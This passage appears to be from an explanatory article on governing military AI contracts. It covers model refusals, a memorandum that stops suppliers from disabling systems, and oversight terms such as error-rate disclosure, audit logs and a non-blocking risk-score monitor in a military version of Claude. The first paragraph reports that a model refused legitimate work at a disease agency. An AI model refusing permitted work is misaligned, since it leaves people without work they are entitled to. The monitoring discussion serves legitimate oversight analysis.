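Unlike a contract, a refusal learned in training stays with the model wherever it runs. But the model may also refuse legitimate work, as it did at the disease agency, and a request often does not show how someone will use the answer. For example, a request to rank ten targets can look the same whether an analyst will read the list or a program will use it to fire weapons.

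Suppliers may soon have less room to negotiate. Mondaq reports that the June memorandum directs national security agencies to use contract clauses ensuring that no company can block the use of an AI system, disable it or materially modify it. This protects troops from losing a tool mid-battle, but a supplier that discovers its model misidentifies ambulances as troop carriers can't switch it off and has to persuade the military to do so. The memorandum also orders agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

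Terms that give the government information are easier to reconcile with such clauses. A contract can require the supplier to disclose the model's test conditions and error rates and to report new faults within a day. It can also require the force to keep logs and let a cleared auditor read them. The military version of Claude includes a monitor that records a risk score for prompts but cannot block them or send the scores to Anthropic. The department's inspector general could use those scores to look for prohibited uses without giving Anthropic access to military operations.
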